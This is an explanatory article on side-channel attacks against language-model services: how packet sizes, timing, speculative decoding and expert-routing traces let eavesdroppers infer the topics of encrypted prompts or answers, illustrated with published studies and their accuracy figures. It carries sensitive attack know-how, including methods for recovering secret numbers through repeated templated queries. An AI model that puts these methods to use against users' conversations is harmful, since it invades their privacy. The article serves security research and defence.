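# How timing and activation records can reveal prompts sent to language models

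## What does a language model server do with a prompt, and what can others observe?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Most people use one by typing a question or an instruction (the prompt), which their device sends over the internet to a company's server. The server then returns an answer. Encryption protects the text on the way, but producing the answer has measurable effects that vary with the text. For example, the text affects how long the server takes, how large the encrypted packets it sends are, and which parts of the neural network are active.

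Security researchers call such an effect a side channel, meaning an unintended source of information, such as time taken or memory used, that reveals what a system is processing. The idea comes from cryptography. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how attackers in that field traditionally measured a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing to recover secret keys. With language models, the target is usually the content of a conversation, and attackers can take measurements at several points along a prompt's path.

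### From prompt to streamed answer

The server first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries.

Servers usually process requests from different customers together in a batch, because graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they do the same arithmetic on many inputs at once. The response time for one prompt therefore depends partly on the other requests the server is handling, which adds noise to any timing measurement. The hardware also affects timing differences. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a study of one timing leak, compared the same model on two Nvidia GPUs and found a much smaller gap between fast and slow responses on the newer H100 than on the older A100.

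The model then answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as its next input, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The user experiences prefill as a pause before any text appears. Engineers call this pause the time to first token and the shorter gaps that follow inter-token delays.

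Decode would be very slow if the model started afresh for every token. At each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention combines information from earlier tokens with the representation of the current one. It needs two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These vectors stay the same as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache (for "key" and "value") and computes new ones only for the newest token. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) explains that the initial computation for a long prompt takes a lot of processing. Many services therefore also keep the cache for later prompts that begin with the same tokens. This practice, called prefix caching, creates a separate timing leak.

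Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of how much of a conversation streaming gives away, distinguishes the tokens that the model generates from the packets that travel over the network. An eavesdropper sees only packets and has to estimate how many tokens each one holds. This is easier because every token requires substantial computation, so tokens leave the model at fairly stable intervals, and packets that arrive at the same rhythm probably belong together. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), some major services already group adjacent tokens or add padding to what they transmit, which makes the estimate harder.

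### What encryption leaves visible

Chat services normally encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS scrambles the content of a message but largely preserves its length. McDonald and Bar Or give the relation for modern encryption schemes as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that a service sends one token per packet and surrounds each token with the same formatting. The tokens "no" and "illegal" differ by five characters, so the two encrypted packets differ by five bytes. An eavesdropper cannot read either word but can see that one is longer. Encryption does not hide the moment at which a packet passes either.

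This is a known property of the protocol, and observers can exploit it without breaking the encryption. Rescorla (2026) states in *RFC 9846*, the TLS 1.3 specification, that observers can analyze the length and timing of encrypted packets and that TLS provides no specific defense against this. Applications can choose to add padding, which observers can't distinguish from content once it is encrypted, and even to send packets that contain only padding. Rescorla also warns that robust defenses are likely to reduce performance, because they delay packets and increase traffic.

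Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write down what remains for an eavesdropper as a list with three entries per packet:

$$F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of packet $i$ relative to the first, $s_i$ is its size, and $d_i$ is its direction, to or from the server. The formula assumes that the eavesdropper can tell where one interaction ends and the next begins.

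Most entries in such a list describe the answer, because a streamed answer can produce hundreds of packets. A typed prompt is usually sent all at once, so its packets reveal little more than its approximate length. An eavesdropper who wants to know what somebody asked generally has to infer it from the sizes and timing of the reply's packets.

### Dense models, experts and activated nodes

An observer inside the server can see more, and how much more depends on the model's design. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a vector of numbers called the hidden state. In a dense model, every token passes through the same subnetworks at each layer. To save computation, a mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) with sets of alternative subnetworks, called experts, and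 sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for instance, has 64 experts at each such layer and uses 6 per token. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces computation by 85 percent.

A small component, the router, makes the choice. In the notation of Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, the router at layer $\ell$ takes the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ of token $t$ and computes

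$$z_{\ell,t} = W_\ell h_{\ell,t}, \qquad p_{\ell,t} = \text{softmax}(z_{\ell,t}), \qquad S_{\ell,t} = \text{TopK}(p_{\ell,t}, k).$$

The matrix $W_\ell$, which the model learned in training, turns the hidden state into one score per expert. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. TopK keeps the $k$ experts with the largest values. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 become about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, and a router with $k = 2$ sends the token to the first and second experts. The layer adds their outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score.

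The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, which reflects both the token and its context, so different text tends to activate different experts. For each token, gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers, and a single layer allows 35,960 sets of four. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) define a routing trace in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* as the record of these sets for every token at every observed layer. The trace lists the selected experts but leaves out their scores and order.

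Someone watching the hardware can learn different things from the two phases of answering a prompt. During prefill, the server groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another, so Ding and colleagues could observe only how many prompt tokens each expert received, which they call the expert load. During decode, the server handles one new token per step, so an observer can in principle see which experts that token activated.

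The term "activated nodes" sometimes appears in discussions of these leaks, with several meanings. In work on mixture-of-experts models, a node is usually an expert, which the router either selects or leaves idle. Elsewhere it may be a single neuron, one of the many small units inside a layer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) mentions a link between activated nodes and latency when it describes an older attack on neural networks, and there "nodes" most naturally means neurons. Other researchers work with the entire hidden state, which is a list of continuous values rather than a set of units that are on or off. A hidden state generally carries more detail than a list of selected experts, since the router computes that list from the hidden state and discards the rest.

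### Three kinds of observation

An observer can measure time, packet traffic or internal activity, and each requires a different position.

Timing is the easiest information to obtain. Any customer can measure how long a service takes to answer their own requests, and someone on the network can estimate the delays for other people's requests. Response times vary with the text for several reasons. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

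Anyone who carries the connection can observe its packet traffic. This could be an internet provider, the operator of a café's Wi-Fi or a government with access to the network. They can see the sizes and directions of packets as well as their timing, and researchers can test these features separately. McDonald and Bar Or, for example, trained some classifiers on packet sizes alone, some on the intervals between packets and some on both.

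Activation telemetry is any record or measurement of a model's internal activity, such as routing traces, expert loads or hidden states. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides side-channel attacks on chatbots into inference timing, cache timing and packet analysis, leaving out activation telemetry. It also mistakenly describes packet analysis as a way to reconstruct what the user typed, but the experiment it relies on, by Roy Weiss and colleagues, reconstructed the chatbot's answers.

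Operators collect some activation telemetry deliberately. Tan and colleagues note that companies may keep routing information for monitoring, debugging, safety auditing or checking whether some experts are overloaded. The record may contain the full routing probabilities for each token, only which experts were selected, or totals over a whole request. Anyone with access to the logs can read it without measuring anything. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that when several parties share the work of running a model, a malicious host that runs some of the layers or experts also directly sees the routing decisions that pass through its machine.

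An outsider has no such record and must infer the activity from its physical effects. Ding and colleagues studied attacks by a malicious program on the victim's own machine and by a co-tenant, another customer whose software runs on the same physical server. Such an attacker might monitor how the victim's work disturbs shared memory, or read a GPU's performance counters, and then estimate which experts were busy. These estimates contain errors that a log does not, so results based on estimates and results based on logs are not interchangeable. Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the attacker already has the routing trace, so their experiments measure how much text can be recovered from a trace, not how difficult it is for an outsider to get one.

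### Profiling

A sequence of packet sizes or a list of busy experts does not directly reveal a conversation's topic, so most attacks use profiling to infer it. The attacker sends known prompts to the same model or a similar one, records the resulting traces, and trains a classifier (a program that learns to assign labels) to match traces with prompts. The attacker then applies the classifier to a trace from an unknown conversation.

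The scale of this preparation varies a lot. For each commercial model, McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and submitted each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and held back 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifier on wording absent from its training data. Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to 10 models 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 labeled interactions. Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b to collect pairs of text and routing trace.

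Ding and colleagues used both kinds of telemetry for one attack. To train their classifiers, they added measuring code to the model and recorded expert activity directly. They used traces inferred from hardware only in the attack itself.

Profiling also limits how far a result applies. Pouryousef and colleagues work in a "closed world", where every conversation belongs to one of the categories in the training data. Their classifier chooses among six types of prompt, such as summarization or code generation, but real traffic may include other types. Attacks on prefix caching are the main ones that don't need profiling, since the attacker can test a guess by comparing response times directly.

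### How researchers measure accuracy

When a classifier searches for one topic, it can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive (TP) is a target conversation that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an unrelated conversation that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it correctly ignores. Three ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

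Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of target conversations that the attacker finds. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated conversations that set off an alarm.

Studies combine these ratios in different ways, which makes their main results hard to compare. Pouryousef and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average recall over all categories. With six categories, random guessing would score about 17 percent. Tan and colleagues, whose attack tests whether a text was part of a model's training data, report recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. McDonald and Bar Or use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how much precision a classifier loses as its recall rises.

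Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that really concern the topic. If $b$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{recall}}{b \times \text{recall} + (1-b) \times \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

On a collection like that of McDonald and Bar Or, with 10,000 target queries and 11,716 others, a hypothetical classifier with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise 9,000 correct alarms and about 117 false ones. Its precision would be almost 99 percent. If only 1,000 conversations concerned the topic and 10 million did not, the same classifier would raise 900 correct alarms and 100,000 false ones, and its precision would fall below 1 percent. To reach 90 percent precision at the same recall, the attacker would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

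McDonald and Bar Or address this problem by estimating precision for a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations per target. This estimate is a projection, because their experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model. That is too few to directly measure a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000, even if the classifier made no mistakes on any of them.

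## Why does response time depend on what the prompt says?

The time a server takes to answer depends on how many tokens it processes and how long each one takes. In a dense model, the time per token barely changes, whether the token belongs to a recipe or a medical diagnosis, because the computation is the same. As a rough approximation,

$$T \approx T_{\text{prefill}} + n\tau,$$

where $T$ is the total time, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\tau$ is the time for one decode step. Someone who measures $T$ can estimate the length of the answer but learns little else directly. Many services, however, use techniques that do less work when the text is easy to predict. With these techniques $\tau$ varies too, and the timing of an answer carries information about its content.

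### What the length of an answer reveals

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, tested the simple case by running four openly available models on their own machine. The time a model took to generate an answer increased almost linearly with the number of tokens in it, with correlations between 0.987 and 1.000. Prefill took so little time that they could ignore it.

Length can be sensitive in itself when an application does one narrow task. In a translation service, for example, it can help reveal the language of the answer. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have vocabularies built mostly around widely used languages, and they break other languages into smaller pieces. A 300-byte answer might be 60 tokens in one language and 150 in another. At 20 milliseconds (ms) per token, the first takes 1.2 seconds and the second takes 3. An eavesdropper can divide the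 size of the encrypted answer by the time it took to get a quantity proportional to the number of bytes per token. Zhang and colleagues combined this with the ratio of output length to input length, since the same sentence also takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

They profiled three translation models with 1,000 requests per language, then tried to identify the target language from 50 requests by the same user. The client was in Ohio and the server in Oregon. Using time instead of exact token counts, they reached an average precision of 83.2 percent for a model called Tower, which had nine possible languages, and 75.8 and 81.3 percent for the other two, which each had twelve. The attack always identified Chinese and Russian correctly but often confused Romance languages with one another. Precision depended heavily on the number of requests. With exact token counts for Tower,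 average precision was 82.5 percent after 50 requests but 48 percent after one. The server handled one request at a time, so no other customers disturbed the measurements.

The second application was classification, in which a model sorts a text into one of two classes and explains its choice. Models tend to write longer explanations for one class than for the other. On 12 such tasks, Zhang and colleagues guessed the class from the token count and the input length with 63 to 67 percent average precision for Google's Gemma2-9B, against 50 percent for random guessing. The attack failed on one task, where explanations for the two classes were about equally long. When the application's instructions contained examples that exaggerated the difference in length, precision rose to 79.2 percent with token counts and 75.8 percent with time alone. An operator might write such examples by accident, but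 the higher figures aren't typical.

Zhang and colleagues could reach OpenAI's GPT-4o only over the internet, and the correlation between length and time was just 0.370. The time per token varied by more than a factor of two, much more than the network delay did. They partly corrected for this by sending their own requests throughout the attack to estimate how fast the service was running, and their average precision was 74.7 percent. They suggest several causes for the weak correlation, including other customers' requests and speculative decoding.

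### A worked example of speculative decoding

A large model produces tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. But when given a finished sequence, it can check all the tokens together in about the time it takes to produce one. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small, fast model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single step. The server keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first rejection. The same step also yields one more token from the large model, which replaces the first rejected token or, if none was rejected, follows the last drafted one.

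Suppose that the small model drafts four tokens at 5 ms each and that the check takes 40 ms. (These numbers are invented.) Each round then takes 60 ms, however many drafts survive. If the large model accepts all four, the server gains five tokens, or one per 12 ms. If it accepts only the first, the server gains two, or one per 30 ms. In general, with $k$ drafts at $d$ ms each, a check of $c$ ms and $a$ accepted drafts,

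$$\text{time per token} = \frac{kd + c}{a + 1}.$$

| Accepted drafts | Tokens gained | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 ms |
| 1 | 2 | 30 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 20 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 15 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 12 ms |

If the large model needs 40 ms to produce a token on its own, speculation saves time when the large model accepts at least one draft and loses time when it accepts none. The number of accepted drafts depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can continue a list of consecutive numbers about as well as a large one, but it will often get the next step of a difficult argument wrong. The prompt therefore affects timing indirectly, by changing how predictable the answer is.

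Speculative decoding has many variants. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) describes REST, which looks up likely continuations in a store of existing text, and LADE, which reuses sequences the model generated earlier. These methods typically make decoding two to five times faster. They get their drafts from different sources, but in all of them the number of tokens gained per step depends on the text.

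Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, looked for signs of such techniques in OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured how long the model took to return the first 100 tokens for easy requests, such as counting to 100, and for harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. Two preview versions from the following winter were about 10 percent faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones. These results show that the time per token had begun to depend on the content, though they don't identify the technique OpenAI used.

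Carlini and Nasr distinguish techniques like speculative decoding, which speed up easy text more than hard text, from those that speed up all computation. Storing the model's weights with fewer digits, for instance, speeds up easy and hard text alike, so it doesn't create this kind of timing leak.

### Layer skipping and uneven expert loads

Some models vary the amount of computation per token by skipping layers. In Mixture of Depths, the model learns during training which tokens can bypass certain layers. Other models use early exit, stopping at an intermediate layer once their prediction looks certain enough. In both cases, an input that needs more layers takes longer to process.

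Carlini and Nasr concluded from the published algorithm that Mixture of Depths would leak information through timing, but they had no public implementation to test. Attacks meant to slow a model down give more direct evidence that skipping layers affects response time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* lists one that slowed early-exit language models by up to a factor of five. The attackers searched for inputs that would keep the network from stopping early, so that figure is close to a worst case. Response times for ordinary prompts on different topics could differ by much less, and a slowdown attack doesn't test whether anyone could tell those prompts apart by timing.

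Mixture-of-experts models have a different source of variation. The router sends every token to the same number of experts, so the total arithmetic stays the same, but some experts may receive more tokens than others. Large models often place their experts on different GPUs, and a layer can't finish until the busiest GPU has finished.

If a layer has eight experts, each on its own GPU, and every token uses two of them, a 400-token prompt produces 800 token assignments. With an even distribution, each expert receives 100. If one expert receives 300, the other seven GPUs have to wait for it, and the expert part of the layer takes roughly three times as long. This is more likely to happen with a prompt whose tokens all resemble one another than with a varied one.

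The survey lists the RepetitionCurse attack, which exploits this kind of imbalance and made Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, 3.06 times slower. It lists a slowdown of two to four times for another routing attack. These prompts, too, were designed to cause delay. Batching several customers' prompts also tends to even out the loads and makes it harder to attribute a delay to one person's prompt. The overall delay is also a very coarse measure of the expert loads, since many different distributions have the same maximum load.

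### Activated nodes and processing time

A neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron that outputs zero is inactive for that input. Its output multiplied by the next layer's weights is always zero, so a chip or program can save time and energy by skipping those multiplications. If it does, an input that activates more neurons takes longer to process.

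This may be what people mean when they say that response time reveals activated nodes, but it applies only to some systems. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that the time saved depends on the hardware and software, and that the standard programs for dense computation on GPUs generally multiply by individual zeros instead of skipping them. On a server that runs these programs, two prompts of the same length can activate very different sets of neurons without causing any difference in time in this way.

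*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks with Timing Side-Channel Leakage* (Nakai, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) describes the older attack that the survey connects with activated nodes. Unlike the attacks on chatbots, it aims to make a network misclassify an input. The attacker makes small changes to an input, such as an image, measures how the processing time changes, and uses those measurements to choose changes that activate more nodes. The additional activity distorts the output until the network assigns the wrong label. Existing defenses hid the network's confidence in its answers, which earlier attacks had relied on, but this attack relied only on processing time.

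A companion paper, *Timing Black-Box Attacks* (Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino, 2021), traces the time difference to the code for the activation function, which took a different amount of time depending on its input. The processor was not skipping inactive neurons. Nakai and colleagues ran small networks on microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household appliances and sensors. These have a single core and very regular timing, so small differences are easy to measure. They confirmed the source of the leak by replacing the activation function's code with code that always takes the same time.

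The attack is weak evidence that someone could work out a prompt from a chatbot's response time. In these experiments, the attacker chose the input, and so already knew it. Processing time also indicates roughly how many nodes were active, not which ones, and many different inputs can activate the same number. A large language model running on GPUs has far more neurons than the networks tested, performs many operations in parallel and shares its hardware with other requests. Attacks that infer topics from activity need a much more detailed record than total time.

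### Telling prompts apart by timing

The timing attacks that first drew attention to this problem in language models relied on speculative decoding and similar techniques. Carlini and Nasr, who worked at Google DeepMind, assumed that an eavesdropper on the network records when each packet arrives. They reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April.

Their basic attack decides which of two known prompts a person has sent. The attacker first profiles both prompts, for example with 100 requests each. The distribution of delays between packets for a prompt is its timing signature. To describe it, Carlini and Nasr used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents a set of measurements as a sum of bell curves:

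$$p(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\mathcal{N}(t;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability density of a delay $t$. Each bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ has a center $\mu_j$ and a width $\sigma_j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The attacker fits one mixture to prompt A and another to prompt B. When a new response comes in, they check which mixture fits its delays better. If the delays are treated as independent, one way to do this is to compute

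$$\text{score} = \sum_i \left[\log p_B(t_i) - \log p_A(t_i)\right],$$

where a negative score points to A and a positive score to B.

The invented server from earlier shows why the method suits speculative decoding. Suppose it sends each token in a separate packet as soon as the check is complete. In pattern A, the large model always accepts four drafts, so five packets arrive almost together, followed by a pause of 60 ms. About 80 percent of the delays are then close to zero and 20 percent are close to 60 ms. In pattern B, the model always accepts one draft, and the shares are 50 and 50. A response with 75 short delays and 25 long ones has a score of about −12, which strongly favors A. Real responses are less regular, but a few hundred tokens can add up to clear evidence even when each delay provides little.

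In the first experiment, one prompt asked for the first 50 numbers in order and the other asked for 50 random numbers. Carlini and Nasr limited the answers to 150 tokens so that the total length wouldn't reveal the prompt. The attack identified the correct prompt nearly every time when tested on openly available implementations of five efficient decoding methods.

In a more realistic experiment, a classifier had to tell whether conversations it had not seen before were about medical advice or programming. After ten messages, it was right in 89.5 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the decoding method, and accuracy increased with the length of the conversation. The differences between methods mean little, since several of them required different underlying models. The attacker also knew that each conversation was about one of the two topics, so random guessing would have been right half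 the time.

Commercial services were harder to attack in some respects. For GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested, the attack distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7 percent accuracy. The pattern of delays changed visibly around the 50th token. For the ordered numbers, the service began to alternate between one slow token and two very fast ones, much as one would expect if it had started generating several tokens per step.

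The attack was at first only 60 percent accurate against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus because the service sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the tenth packet in one response might not correspond to the tenth packet in another. The service also wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so packet sizes fell into distinct groups for one token, two tokens and so on. Carlini and Nasr fitted a bell curve to each group, assigned every packet to the most likely group, and used the estimated token counts to realign the delays. This raised accuracy to 100 percent, so the result, often cited as a timing attack, also depended on packet sizes.

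On the ChatGPT website, Gaussian mixture models were right less than 30 percent of the time, so the researchers switched to a small neural network that received both delays and packet sizes. From a single response, the network distinguished medical from programming questions with 79 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o. In a separate test with ChatGPT stories in ten languages, it identified the right language about 49 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to recognize. The topic test used only 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, so the network could have learned to recognize individual questions rather than topics if the same questions appeared in both the training and test data.

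These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. A signature works only while the provider serves the model in the same way, and some of the signatures Carlini and Nasr collected stopped working within about a month.

### Active attacks with repeated queries

An eavesdropper normally gets one response per question. Carlini and Nasr also considered an attacker who can make the victim's software send the same private text repeatedly, each time with a different addition. Their example is a company that offers a research tool built on another company's language model. The user's text stays on the user's device and the tool's maker can't see the answers, but it controls the template around the text and can observe how long each response takes.

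The repetition helps because each addition changes the answer and produces a new timing pattern. Two questions with similar timing patterns alone may have quite different ones when the model has to answer briefly or in the style of a pirate. The attacker trains a separate classifier for each addition and combines their predictions. In the experiment, the private text was one of 1,000 known questions. Using 100 additions, the attacker identified the right question every time with all five decoding methods. Twenty additions were enough when the researchers ignored network delays.

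This still requires a list of candidates. Without one, the attacker can learn a secret number in a prompt by adding a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it begins with a certain digit. The question needs a wording that the small draft model gets wrong and the large model gets right. With the best wording found, the small model always answered "no". If the correct answer was also "no", the large model accepted the draft and the second token followed quickly. If it was "yes", the large model rejected the draft, the server had to draft again, and the second token came late. The delay before the second token therefore revealed the answer. On the invented server above, the late token would take another 60 ms.

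The two models usually agreed on a simple question, so its timing was informative only 56.2 percent of the time. Carlini and Nasr then had GPT-4o rephrase the question over ten rounds and kept the versions that best separated the two models. The success rate rose to 97.2 percent for a large model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 99.3 percent for one with 70 billion.

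The percentages measure how often a question about one digit produced the intended difference between the models, not the share of phone or card numbers that an attacker could recover in full. Recovering a long number requires many correct answers. If each step succeeded 97.2 percent of the time, sixteen independent steps would all succeed about 63 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the attack sometimes gets a digit wrong, and suggest using it to narrow down the possibilities before trying the remaining candidates. They also tried to compute suitable additions directly from the model's weights, which worked for short lists of known prompts but not for secret numbers.

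### Packet sizes carry a stronger signal than time

Wei and colleagues repeated the timing attack under different conditions and compared it with one based on packet sizes. When a server sends all the tokens from one round of speculative decoding in a single packet, a larger packet generally means the large model accepted more drafts. The sequence of sizes reveals the pattern of correct and incorrect drafts. Network congestion doesn't affect packet sizes as it does delays.

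One attack targets a hypothetical medical chatbot that answers a limited set of questions. The attacker profiles each question with up to 30 requests and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the packet sizes. The classifier must then identify which of 50 questions a patient asked, so random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. In local tests with research software, accuracy was 100 percent for REST, 95.2 percent for a method with a separate draft model and 91.6 percent for LADE. These tests used a temperature of 0.3, which makes repeated answers fairly similar. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

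Wei and colleagues compared packet sizes with timing on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The server ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A random forest identified the question 77.6 percent of the time from packet sizes and 14.4 percent of the time from the delays between packets. With a Gaussian mixture model, the classifier that Carlini and Nasr had mostly used, accuracy from timing was only 2.6 percent, hardly better than guessing. Wei and colleagues then simulated a heavily loaded server by making the delays more variable. The random forest's accuracy fell to 6.4 percent with timing but stayed at exactly 77.6 percent with packet sizes, as expected if the simulation altered only the delays.

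These results are consistent with the high accuracy in the earlier study, because choosing among 50 similar medical questions is much harder than choosing between two topics, and 14.4 percent is still about seven times the rate for random guessing. But they suggest that timing alone is a poor way to identify a particular question over a real network. The vLLM server in this test sent every token separately, and timing also helped the attack work out which packets belonged to the same round before adding up their sizes.

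The underlying leak is not specific to the models of 2024. vLLM supports speculative decoding, which the 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* still lists as a source of leaks, through packet sizes as well as timing. The survey reports that the attack exceeded 90 percent accuracy on production vLLM systems, but the figures above 90 percent come from the local tests. McDonald and Bar Or's 2025 experiments offer newer evidence from commercial services about what timing and packet sizes each reveal.

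Randomness in the answers makes the attack less accurate. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy on the vLLM server fell from 77.6 to 24 percent because the same question no longer produced the same text. Rewording the questions also lowers accuracy. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on paraphrases, accuracy was at most 18.8 percent for LADE and 40 percent for REST.

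In the most demanding test, the attacker didn't know the chatbot's questions and trained on a list of 50 common diseases instead. A guess counted as correct if another language model judged that the guessed disease had symptoms similar to those of the real one. Accuracy was between 23 and 36 percent, compared with 6 percent for random guesses from the same list. An eavesdropper could learn something about a patient's condition without knowing the exact question, but would be wrong about two times out of three even with the most vulnerable method.

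## How well can an eavesdropper identify the topic of an encrypted conversation?

Identifying the topic of an encrypted conversation is easier than recognizing a particular question, which the tests on the medical chatbot showed to be difficult. Different questions about a topic tend to get answers with similar vocabulary, length and layout. These similarities affect the sizes and arrival times of packets, which encryption doesn't hide.

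Suppose a chatbot sends each token in its own packet with 150 bytes of formatting, and an answer begins "Yes, money laundering is illegal." If the tokenizer keeps every word whole and includes the space before it, the tokens have 3, 1, 6, 11, 3, 8 and 1 characters. The packets then have 153, 151, 156, 161, 153, 158 and 151 bytes, ignoring the small constant that encryption adds. The classifier receives the sequence of these sizes and the delays between packets.

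Another answer to the same question will produce a different sequence, but some features will recur. "Laundering" is an unusually long token, for example, and it will often follow a token of six characters. With enough labeled examples, a classifier can learn that such patterns are more common in answers about money laundering, even if no single packet identifies the topic. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) prove in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that some leakage is unavoidable when two kinds of content produce sufficiently different traffic and the system, for the sake of efficiency, does little to disguise the difference.

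### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known attack of this kind on chatbots. The attack went beyond finding the topic and tried to reconstruct the text of the answer from the lengths of its tokens. Many services at the time sent each new token together with all the previous ones, so an attacker could find the new token's length by subtracting the size of the previous message from the size of the current one. When a service sent each token separately, the attacker could subtract the fixed size of the formatting instead.

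Token lengths alone leave a huge number of possibilities. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are nearly 800,000 ways to fill the gaps. To narrow them down, the researchers trained language models to translate sequences of token lengths into English. They first split each sequence at tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation marks. One model then predicted the opening segment of the answer, and another predicted each later segment using the previous segment's text as context. The researchers trained both models on GPT-4's answers, which helped because chatbots often reuse the same opening phrases.

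Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 responses and scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success, a threshold they chose after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the topic of the originals. By this standard, the attack inferred the topic of 53 percent of the opening segments. It reconstructed 27 percent of the segments closely, with scores above 0.9. In their abstract, they present these figures as percentages of responses, but for whole responses the figures were 38 and 9 percent.

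The threshold for success is also quite low. In one case, the original sentence was about certain foods helping with mental focus and productivity. The attack produced a sentence about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation, which scored 0.53 and counted as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about food and health but been wrong about the person's concern.

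The attack succeeded more often when its training data closely resembled the victim's conversations. Its success rate fell to 28 percent for opening segments on topics the training data didn't cover, and to about 5 percent when its models had learned from ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the rate ranged from 18 to 53 percent. It was lowest for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs and so hid their individual lengths.

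Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024. Most patched their services within a month, for instance by adding text of random length to each message, but four companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity, did not respond. The patches made it harder to infer the lengths of individual tokens, but left open whether a classifier could still recognize a topic from the traffic as a whole.

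### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested an attack called Whisper Leak on 28 commercially available models. The attack is designed to detect whether a conversation concerns one chosen topic, not to recover its text. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic.

A language model wrote the 100 versions of the target question. Some were blunt ("Is money laundering illegal?"), while others asked about penalties, international law or the duties of banks. The unrelated questions from Quora covered subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding courses. McDonald and Bar Or inserted extra spaces at random places in every question to keep caching from affecting the measurements. They also shuffled the target and background questions together, because otherwise a classifier might have learned to recognize when the server was busy instead of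 the topic. A high sampling temperature made the answers vary.

They compared three types of classifier:

- LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. It treats all the sizes and delays in a response as one long list of numbers.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of what came before. This one read each response in both directions and learned which parts to weigh most heavily.
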